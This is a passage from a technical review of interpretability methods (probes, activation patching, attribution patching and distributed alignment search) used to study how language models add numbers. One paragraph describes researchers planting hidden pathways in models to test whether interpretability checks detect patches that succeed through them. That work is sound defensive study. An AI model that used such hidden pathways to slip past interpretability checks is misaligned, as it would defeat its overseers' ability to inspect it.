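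Wen and colleagues then trained probes with hidden layers on activations from every layer of the model. These probes could barely read the raw sum, the correct digit or the written digit until layer 24, where accuracy jumped. Accuracy on the carry fluctuated more in the middle layers before peaking with the others. Linear probes could also read the correct digit from about layer 24. But the logit lens, the layer-by-layer prediction method that Zhou and colleagues used on GPT-2-XL, found little before layer 30, so using it on Qwen3-4B would place the answer about six layers too late.

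The jump at layer 24 may occur because the network adds there, or because attention brings the operands' digits to the position there and the probe then does part of the addition. Probes for the individual operands would help distinguish these explanations. Wen and colleagues also report no control with an untrained network or random labels, although the near-chance results in earlier layers make pure memorisation unlikely.

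To explain the errors, they propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some noise and then rounds down. If the potential is 1.02, a small underestimate turns a carry of 1 into 0, and the digit comes out one too low. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, this gives an error rate of about 34% at a potential of 1.02, 2% at 1.10 and practically zero at 1.50.

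The model's errors followed this pattern and clustered near whole-number potentials. The formula with σ ≈ 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. In one test at the fifth digit, 657 of 705 errors were off by one. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, with a somewhat looser fit.

However, this curve comes from the sums and the model's answers, not from the probes, and it is compatible with other mechanisms. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models look only one digit ahead, which would also produce errors near whole numbers. In a sum of three numbers, if the digits in the next column add up to 9, that column alone doesn't determine whether a carry from further right will bring its total to 10 or more.

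The probes provide separate evidence that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they computed them from the probe's raw sum and the true carry, but only 90.5% when they used the true raw sum and the probe's carry. So the raw sum is easier to read from the model's final activations than the carry is. Part of that difference may come from the carry probe, since a continuous potential is hard to read precisely near a whole number.

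### How regularisation changes the direction

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers often treat it as the direction in which the network stores the quantity. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the penalty λ can completely change which direction the probe picks. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With n examples, the weight on each component is

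w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a component with a tiny variance can get a large weight from a small chance covariance. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component that the network uses has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight (covariance divided by variance) is 1/4 = 0.25. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 will typically have a chance covariance of about 0.00011, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. Setting λ to 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to both denominators. The useful component's weight falls to 0.19 and the irrelevant one's to about 0.0001.

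Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, using prompts that end in "was born in 19". They replaced the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same part of a second person's, then measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's birth decade. They compared the probe with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make such swaps work.

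| Direction | Probe error | Error after swap | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. The ridge probe fitted worse, but swapping along its direction roughly halved the error. Penalties above 10,000 made the swaps less effective.

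Testing on held-out data sometimes exposes the problem. On birth years, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's barely changed. But on a small transformer trained to predict a random process with three hidden states, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error even on held-out data. Steering with it still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy.

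Neither of their tests involved sums, and their theory covers regression probes but not the logistic probes that most researchers use for digits and carries. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a useful direction. Dalton's logistic carry probes were trained with a penalty, but editing activations along the probes' direction did not change the model's answers accordingly.

### Signs of failure and practical uses

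Most of the ways a probe can mislead leave some trace in the data, provided the researcher has run the relevant comparison.

| Problem | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| The probe adds the operands | The total becomes readable as soon as the operands do, while its cosine stays near an R² of 0 |
| The probe memorises | Accuracy falls on new operand pairs, or the probe learns random labels almost as well |
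| Random features supply the target | Trained and untrained networks give similar curves across layers |
| The probe reads the written digit instead of the correct one | Accuracy collapses on sums the network gets wrong |
| The target has the wrong form | One kind of probe fails at every layer while another succeeds |
| The probe relies on low-variance directions | Activations hardly vary along its direction, and edits along it have little effect |

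Probing remains useful despite these problems because it tests for a specific, named quantity and takes little compute. Dalton fitted 7,744 probes for one study. A trained probe also works on a single run of the model, whereas activation patching needs a second. Sun and colleagues used this to catch errors as they happened, by comparing the output of a probe for the correct digit with that of a probe for the digit the model was about to write. Such detectors were more than 90% accurate on plain sums and, without retraining, more than 80% accurate on the steps of word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and introduced no errors into the correct ones. But when Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on Qwen3-4B's ten-digit sums, the share of correct digits fell from 86.3% to 79.9%.

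## Locating the computation by activation patching

Activation patching is used to find which parts of the network the answer depends on. Probing alone can't show this, because a probe can decode a carry from a layer where the network doesn't use it.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with two prompts, such as "23+45=" (the clean prompt) and "23+41=" (the counterfactual, or corrupted, prompt). Both prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each token position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

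1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record its scores for 68 and 64.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from 64 towards 68.
5. Repeat this for every layer and position, and average over many pairs of sums.

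With 32 layers and four tokens, a sweep over the residual stream takes 128 patched runs per pair.

To make pairs comparable, researchers usually normalise the result:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is a logit difference, here the logit of 68 minus the logit of 64. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and swaps the two numbers in the corrupted prompt.

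In an invented example, the logit difference is +4.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. Patching the residual stream at "=" raises the corrupted prompt's logit difference to +2.6. The recovery is (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.8, so the patch closes 80% of the gap.

Nanda warns in *Attribution Patching* that a patch can also score well by doing damage. If it erased the network's preference between the two numbers, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 3/7, or 0.43, even though the patch had restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately helps, because a real recovery should raise the logit of 68.

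Some results of a sweep are known in advance. Before the first layer, patching "45" must give a recovery of 1, because that token is the only difference between the prompts. After the last layer, patching "=" must also give 1, because the model computes its answer from that position. The results in between show at which layers the information moves and whether it passes through other tokens on the way.

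### Choosing the counterfactual

Activation patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. With "23+45" and "23+41", the activations at "23" and "+" are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect, even though the model needs the 23 to compute the sum. The same problem affects components that respond to something the two sums share. The totals, 68 and 64, are both even and in the sixties, and neither sum involves a carry. A neuron that promotes even totals could be essential to the answer and still show no effect when patched.

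| Counterfactual to 23+45 (68) | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 23+41 (64) | Second operand, units digit of the total | First operand, tens digit, parity of the total, no carry |
| 24+45 (69) | First operand, units digit, parity of the total | Second operand, tens digit, no carry |
| 23+49 (72) | Second operand, both digits of the total, carry | First operand, parity of the total |
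| 21+47 (68) | Both operands | The total, no carry |

To find out how the model recognises the operation, a researcher has to change the operator between prompts. Stolfo and colleagues did this by asking for the sum of two numbers in one prompt and their product in the other. The early MLP blocks at the operator's tokens then had a large effect.

An experiment in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) shows how the choice of prompts determines what patching finds. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B two prompts that ended in "3+3=". In one, every worked example had a total that was one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model often continued the pattern and answered 7. In the other, the examples were correct. Patching between the two led the researchers to attention heads that carry the "+1" from the examples to the final sum. When they replaced the outputs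 of six of these heads with those from the prompt with correct examples, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary total every time. The experiment doesn't show how the model gets from 3+3 to 6, because the model does that in both runs.

### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary.

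The two tests can disagree. Suppose two attention heads both copy 45 to "=". Restoring either one may be enough to bring back 68, but corrupting either one does little because the other still supplies the 45, so only restoring finds the heads. Now suppose the prompts are "23+45" and "31+52", and each head copies one operand. Corrupting either head spoils the answer, so corrupting finds both. Restoring only the first misses it, because the network then has 23 and 52, which add up to 75, and neither 68 nor the corrupted total of 83 gains much.

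Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed exactly how the two measurements are related:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the invented example, restoring a component raised the logit difference from −3.0 to +2.6, an effect of 5.6. If corrupting the same component in the clean run only lowers the difference from +4.0 to +3.0, the effect of corrupting is 1.0 and the interaction is −4.6. A large negative interaction suggests that other components can do the same job.

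The interaction provably disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it has been found to be small when the two prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked attention heads almost identically on a grammar task where one word changed between singular and plural (a rank correlation of 0.996). On Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year so that a war ends after it began, the correlation was 0.513, and in the larger GPT-2 XL it was 0.10. So a ranking of components is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

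### Measuring the change

The metric also affects which components seem important. Suppose that 68 and 64 are the only plausible answers. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of 68 from 5% to 27% if the difference was −3, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was +4. Accuracy doesn't change in either case, since the model's preferred answer stays the same. The logit difference rises by 2 both times, so it is better for finding components that each contribute a little. Accuracy is more useful for testing whether a whole proposed mechanism gives the right answer.

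Stolfo and colleagues averaged the relative increase in the probability of the answer to the cached prompt and the relative decrease in the probability of the other answer. Because each term divides by a probability, a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a relative increase of 99. They repeated the analysis with differences in log probabilities and reached the same conclusions.

### How much to replace

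Researchers can patch the whole residual vector at a position, the output of one attention head or MLP block, a single neuron, or one direction within a vector. The residual vector contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so a successful patch shows that the necessary information has arrived by that layer, but not which component supplied it. Patching the output of one head or MLP block isolates that component's contribution.

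Many smaller patches have effects too weak to change the answer alone, and there are far more of them to test. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 460,000 MLP neurons, and patching each one takes a separate run for every pair of prompts. Researchers therefore tend to start with whole vectors, then look more closely at the layers that matter.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Nanda's method treats the network as if its output changed in a straight line with each activation. The estimated effect of restoring an activation is

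(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient,

where the gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation in the corrupted run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough for every component. For patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times.

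The approximation works best for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it was good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for whole residual vectors and for the first MLP block. For example, a neuron might promote totals ending in 8 and be off in the run on "23+41=". A small change to the output of the head that supplies the 41 leaves the neuron off, so the gradient through it is zero. Replacing 41 with 45 would switch the neuron on, but attribution patching would miss this part of the head's effect.

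*AtP* (2024) describes two ways that attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, can miss important components. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes hardly affect it, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing the activation entirely. In other cases, large positive and negative effects cancel out. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to fix the first problem, and dropping parts of the gradient to disrupt the cancellation in the second.

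*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error by also running the real patches. Greater-Than was the task closest to addition. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model, on Greater-Than | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
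| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |

They trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as the activation moves. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the largest missing term is ½δᵀHδ, which can be computed with one more backward pass. The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patched component. The curvature at the component itself was almost uncorrelated with this (0.04), and using it for the correction made the estimates much worse.

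The size of the missing term relative to the original estimate also helps flag bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The correction can also increase the error. On a task about names, a single correction raised Pythia-410M's error from 22% to 47%, and only the version with several smaller steps improved on the original. It makes sense to use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then run real patches on it.

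### Where language models add

In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues were the first to locate where language models do arithmetic. They patched attention and MLP blocks at every token of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" The questions covered all four operations, and each came after two worked examples. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, patching had large effects at the first MLP block on the operands' tokens, and at the attention blocks of layers 11–18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 on the last token.

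They propose that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the MLP blocks produce the result. Their main evidence is that the late MLP blocks lost most of their effect when the two sums in a pair had the same total. The attention blocks had about the same effect whether or not the totals differed, peaking at layer 13 in both cases, as one would expect if they carry operands. The late MLP blocks' effect also dropped in three other models, and in GPT-J when the numbers were written as words.

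Their test of fine-tuning is less conclusive. Pythia 2.8B could hardly answer three-operand questions until they fine-tuned it on some, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. After fine-tuning, the late MLP blocks' share of the total MLP effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. But the share also doubled for pairs of questions with the same answer, from 6.7% to 13.6%, so not all of the increase can come from producing the result.

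In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) traced the computation to individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They patched activations between unrelated prompts, such as "226−68=" and "21+17=", which can reveal components that respond to either operand or to the operator. The resulting circuit includes most of the MLP blocks but very few attention heads, each of which copies information from one token position to the final position.

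To test the circuit, they replaced the activation of each component outside it with that component's average over arithmetic prompts. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every component averaged. This score is weaker evidence than it seems because the circuit keeps most of the MLP blocks. The score also uses the correct answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, so it can be close to 1 even when another answer has a slightly higher logit.

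After patching MLP neurons one at a time, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness. They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands and looked for recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those results. They classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation as following at least one such partial rule.

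Then they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on sums it had previously got right.

| Operation | Accuracy on sums the rule covers | Accuracy on other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The damage is greater on sums where the rule applies, as the account of addition by partial rules predicts, but other sums are also affected. In another test, removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

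These ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels help predict when, but weaker evidence that the labels describe the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues chose the kinds of rule by looking at the patterns, and a neuron qualified for a rule if 60% of the relevant sums matched. A shortage of matching neurons also doesn't explain the model's mistakes, since sums it got wrong had more of them on average than sums it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on the mistakes. A rule about remainders could equally be part of addition by rotation.

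In February 2026, Yan determined when information moves to the last token in Llama 3 8B. The experiment used sums of numbers up to 999 and copied whole residual vectors from one prompt to another, either at the last token or at all the others. A patch counted as successful only if the model gave the exact total for the prompt that supplied the vectors.

| Layer after which the patch was made | Success at the last token | Success at all other tokens |
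|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

Switching off attention gave a matching result. Without attention from layer 17 onwards, accuracy fell to about zero, but without attention from layer 18 onwards, it stayed at 99.9% or more. Yan places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and 17 in others. The two experiments are consistent if the attention block of layer 17 makes the last necessary transfer. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for the same model also includes attention heads in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers.

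The strict metric may make the boundary look sharper than it is. If the last token had received only one operand by layer 16, a patch there would produce a mixed total and count as a failure, just like a patch that did nothing. Yan's study also covers only one model, which writes each total as a single token. A model that writes one digit at a time may have to use the operands again for each digit.

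### Backup components

Patching one component at a time can miss a component that has a backup. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copy the name to the output, but if researchers disable them, other heads change their behaviour and take over. Corrupting a backup head while the main heads work has little effect, so the backup head looks unimportant. The main heads also look less important than they are, because the backup heads compensate when the main heads are corrupted.

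Effects don't simply add up when researchers patch many components together. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, which lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Some additions still came out right after a whole rule was removed because other rules still favoured the correct total, which suggests a similar overlap for sums.

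*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) explains why single patches can't settle such cases. Let a be the output of an earlier component and b the output of a later one that normally follows it along a straight line, b = ma + c. If the researcher patches the earlier component, the later one recomputes and stays on the line. If the researcher patches the later one, a keeps its clean value a₀. In every one of these runs, the product

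(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero. Two accounts of the network that differ only by a multiple of this product therefore fit all the single patches equally well, but can predict different results when both components change.

The remedy is to patch both at once. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, joint patches made this kind of interaction more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square. But interactions can be small. For one pair of heads in the circuit for names, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

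### States the network would never produce

After a patch, the network may be in a state that no prompt would produce. If the last token's vector comes from 23+45 while the other tokens' vectors still come from 23+41, each vector is normal but the combination is not. Replacing only part of a vector can also make the vector itself unnatural. Suppose a network places numbers on a circle with a period of 100, so that 0 is at (1, 0) and 25 is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from 0 and the second from 25 gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle and represents no number.

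*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that exchanging coordinates between activations will eventually produce unnatural ones for nearly every possible shape of the natural activations. It also found that several common methods produce unnatural activations. These are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use and that pathway produces the expected answer.

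In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting patches that succeed through them. The pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the two tasks, one on grammar and one on pronouns. Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify these patches. On the pronoun task, they were often closer to natural activations than the other patches were. A better check was to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and see whether the answer stayed the same, but this became unreliable when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its range.

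In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons taking values outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar experiment. However, that experiment used a direction trained to produce the desired answer, with the main directions in the data excluded. Copying a whole activation from a real prompt doesn't require searching for a direction, so it is less likely to work through a hidden pathway.

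### A location without an algorithm

A reliable patch shows where information is but doesn't show what the network does with it. Yan's patches at layer 17 would succeed whether the last token already contained the total or contained only the two operands, with the remaining 15 layers doing the adding. Similarly, if patching one late MLP block gives a recovery of 0.8, the network could be using column addition, stored answers, partial rules or rotation. Nikankin and colleagues identified the rules only by also examining which sums activate each neuron and which answers it promotes.

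A location found in one model may not apply to another. Bhardia and colleagues patched six models that all compared four-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy. In the Qwen models, the comparison depended on one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. Patching alone can't determine whether the models use different algorithms or the same one in different places.

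## Testing whether a decoded number is used

For the prompt "23+45=", a probe can show that the units digit 8 is readable at "=", and a patch can show that the answer depends on something at "=", but neither shows that the answer depends on the 8. To test this, researchers combine the two methods. They change only the part of the activation that seems to encode the 8 and check whether the model gives the answer they predicted. If they change the 8 to a 9, the answer should go from 68 to 69. If it goes to 71 instead, the edit affected the answer, but the hypothesis was wrong.

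### Three ways to change one quantity

Steering uses a probe's own direction. Suppose a linear probe reads a quantity from the activation h as w·h + k, and the researcher wants the reading to be t. The smallest change that achieves this is

h′ = h + [(t − k − w·h) / ‖w‖²] w.

This guarantees a new probe reading, but the model's answer changes only if later layers use the same direction.

Researchers can also patch in a fitted curve. They write down how the activation should vary with a number a, for example

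h(a) ≈ C B(a),

where B(a) is a list of functions of a and regression supplies the matrix C. Then they replace the real activation with the formula's output. If the formula leaves out something the model needs, the patch should restore the answer less well than the real activation does.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesised algorithm instead. Take "23+45=" as the original prompt and "31+52=" as the counterfactual. Swapping only the first operand should give 31+45=76, swapping only the second should give 23+52=75, and swapping the total should give 83. With activations h_o and h_c from the two prompts, the patched activation is

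h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a small subspace. Rᵀh gives the activation's coordinates in that subspace, so the formula swaps those coordinates and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, to make the predicted answer as likely as possible. The researcher then reports interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

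### A helix for each number

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched fitted curves into GPT-J. They modelled the residual stream at the first operand with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

This nine-function curve is called a generalized helix because a circle combined with a line makes a helix. It was fitted by reducing the activations to 100 principal components and using linear regression.

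They ran the model on a sum such as 71+45 and replaced the activation at 71 with the helix's value for 23. They then measured how much the logit of 68, the answer to 23+45, increased on average over 100 pairs of prompts. The table compares the helix with four alternatives, each at its best layer.

| What they patched in | Rise in the logit of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
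| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the real activation's effect. The first nine principal components keep more of the activations' variance than any other nine-dimensional approximation, including the helix, but the helix keeps more of the information the model uses to compute the sum.

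Two controls suggest that the helix formula didn't succeed just because it is flexible. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in its values for the other 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activation also did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

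They also found a quantity that is easy to decode but too imprecise to add with. After GPT-J's first layer, a straight line fits the representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but the typical error is still about 1.6 per number. Adding two numbers by their positions on this line gave the right total less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

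The helix does not capture everything about how GPT-J represents numbers. For multiplying by 1.5, patching in the helix raised the right answer's logit by 5.16, while patching in the principal components raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse on integer division and on solving x−a=0.

At "=", a helix fitted for the total beat 27 principal components at some layers. By patching individual blocks, Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the MLP blocks of layers 14–18 build this helix and those of layers 19–27 turn it into logits. This is good evidence about how GPT-J represents the total, but weaker evidence about how it computes the total, because the clock algorithm requires multiplying the operands' sines and cosines, and they could not isolate that step. The helix for the total had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they suspect is because that model's MLP blocks have a different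 design.

### Can a trained subspace be trusted?

DAS trains R to produce the predicted answer, so it may find a way to force that answer instead of finding the variable the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit.

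Only the third unit both varies with x and affects the output. The first varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output, so it is called dormant.

Patching from a run with x=5 into a run with x=1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output matches the prediction even though the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the runs from the first unit, which does not affect the output, and added half of it to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

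This risk is greater when researchers patch MLP neurons. Each MLP block in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so at least 12,288 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to the task, and found a direction that seemed to encode the order of two names. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and further experiments confirmed a direction they found there.

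To detect such cases, they remove the part of the direction that does not affect the next matrix's output, then patch along what is left. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch depended on the removed part.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check also rejects good directions. They applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which is a good direction, without rescaling the shortened direction to length 1, and only 20% of the effect survived. With rescaling, which they say Makelov and colleagues' implementation used, the full effect survives. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and it keeps 40% without rescaling, more than the good direction. So neither version of the check can identify the misleading direction in this network.

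Wu and colleagues also object to Makelov and colleagues' use of changes in the logit difference to measure success. The directions DAS found in GPT-2's MLP blocks had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0–4.2%, although the model got 91.6% of the prompts right. Wu and colleagues would count 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that activations will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so this is a fact about distributed representations and not an illusion.

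High accuracy on new pairs therefore offers some protection, but a dormant pathway can still produce the right answer. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in real language models, but Wu and colleagues consider the Makelov team's experimental evidence weak.

DAS is also informative only because R is limited to linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complex nonlinear maps between activations and variables can match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, a successful swap would give no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

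### Counting months by adding numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) combined probing, DAS and ablation in one study of Llama-3.1-8B. The study used plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent months on a circle, so the model could find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. It could also add 6+8=14 and convert 14 to February.

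DAS was trained to swap the starting value, the offset or the answer at the last token, using 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task, and was tested on 512 others. The operands were easiest to swap just before the MLP block of layer 18, and the answer became easy to swap just after it.

| Task | Starting value, before the block | Offset, before the block | Answer, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
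| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the block, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points. Yan's whole-vector patches on the closely related Llama 3 8B could not distinguish whether the last token held the total or only the operands. Here, the separate swaps show that the operands of a month question are still distinct just before the block. The evidence for plain sums is weaker, because DAS could separate the two operands in fewer than two-thirds of pairs. This may be because the model stores both numbers in overlapping directions, so a patch can't change one without disturbing the other.

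Feucht and colleagues then used probes to look for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token in every layer, but could not reliably find it at the last token until layers 22–25. By itself, this is weak evidence against rotation around a circle of twelve, because they searched only the top five principal components and a probe can miss a structure that is present.

Patching between tasks gave much stronger evidence. Each patch copied the part of the activation in the two tasks' combined answer subspaces from one prompt to the other. Copying from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February", the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. The patches worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks, and on months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch.

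The reverse patch reveals the total before the model converts it to a month. For example, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. The patch produced the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Two questions with the same answer gave different numbers if their totals differed, such as 3 and 15 for March. The patch never made the name of a month more likely. When the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the total to a month.

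These patches also weaken the objection that DAS merely finds a way to force an answer. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task, so training did not reward transfer from months to sums. They also worked in the residual stream, where dormant pathways are less of a concern.

Weekdays fit less neatly. If Monday counts as 1, patches from weekdays into sums gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5. In a later experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for either choice.

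### Why 14 sometimes becomes 114

Patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum raises the probability of 14, but it also raises the probability of 114, and 114 is sometimes the more likely of the two. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it counts months, because the totals are small.

Fourier features would explain why the extra answer is exactly 100 higher. The periods found for sums were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and circles with these periods can't separate 14 from 114 or 22 from 122. They do separate 14 from closer numbers. For example, 24 and 64 are both opposite 14 on the circle of period 20. To choose between 14 and 114, the model needs something like the linear part of the helix, which a month question apparently doesn't supply.

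### Steering with probes trained on sums

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total, then used those probes to steer the model on the other tasks. This is a demanding test because the probes' training data included no month questions. For "four months after March", the total is 7, and steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

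For each period T, let r be the distance from the centre of the circle in the original run. To steer towards a total of n′, they set the two probe readings to

αr cos(2πn′/T) and αr sin(2πn′/T).

With α=1, this moves the activation around the circle without changing its distance from the centre. The experiments used α=10, which places it ten times as far from the centre. On average, the model then favoured the intended answer in all four tasks, but results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January".

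The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions in the predicted way, since an irrelevant direction would be unlikely to produce the right month for each target. It doesn't show that the features control the answer at their normal strength. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to place an activation ten times as far from the centre, and Grant and colleagues found that edits along a single average direction can produce unnatural activations even when the model gives the intended answers. Feucht and colleagues take the high α as a sign that these features don't fully override the later computation.

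A follow-up on the same model supports this. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on month questions with much larger offsets, and it answered only 36.3% correctly. They then trained it to place the starting month and the offset more precisely on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, although this training never rewarded correct answers.

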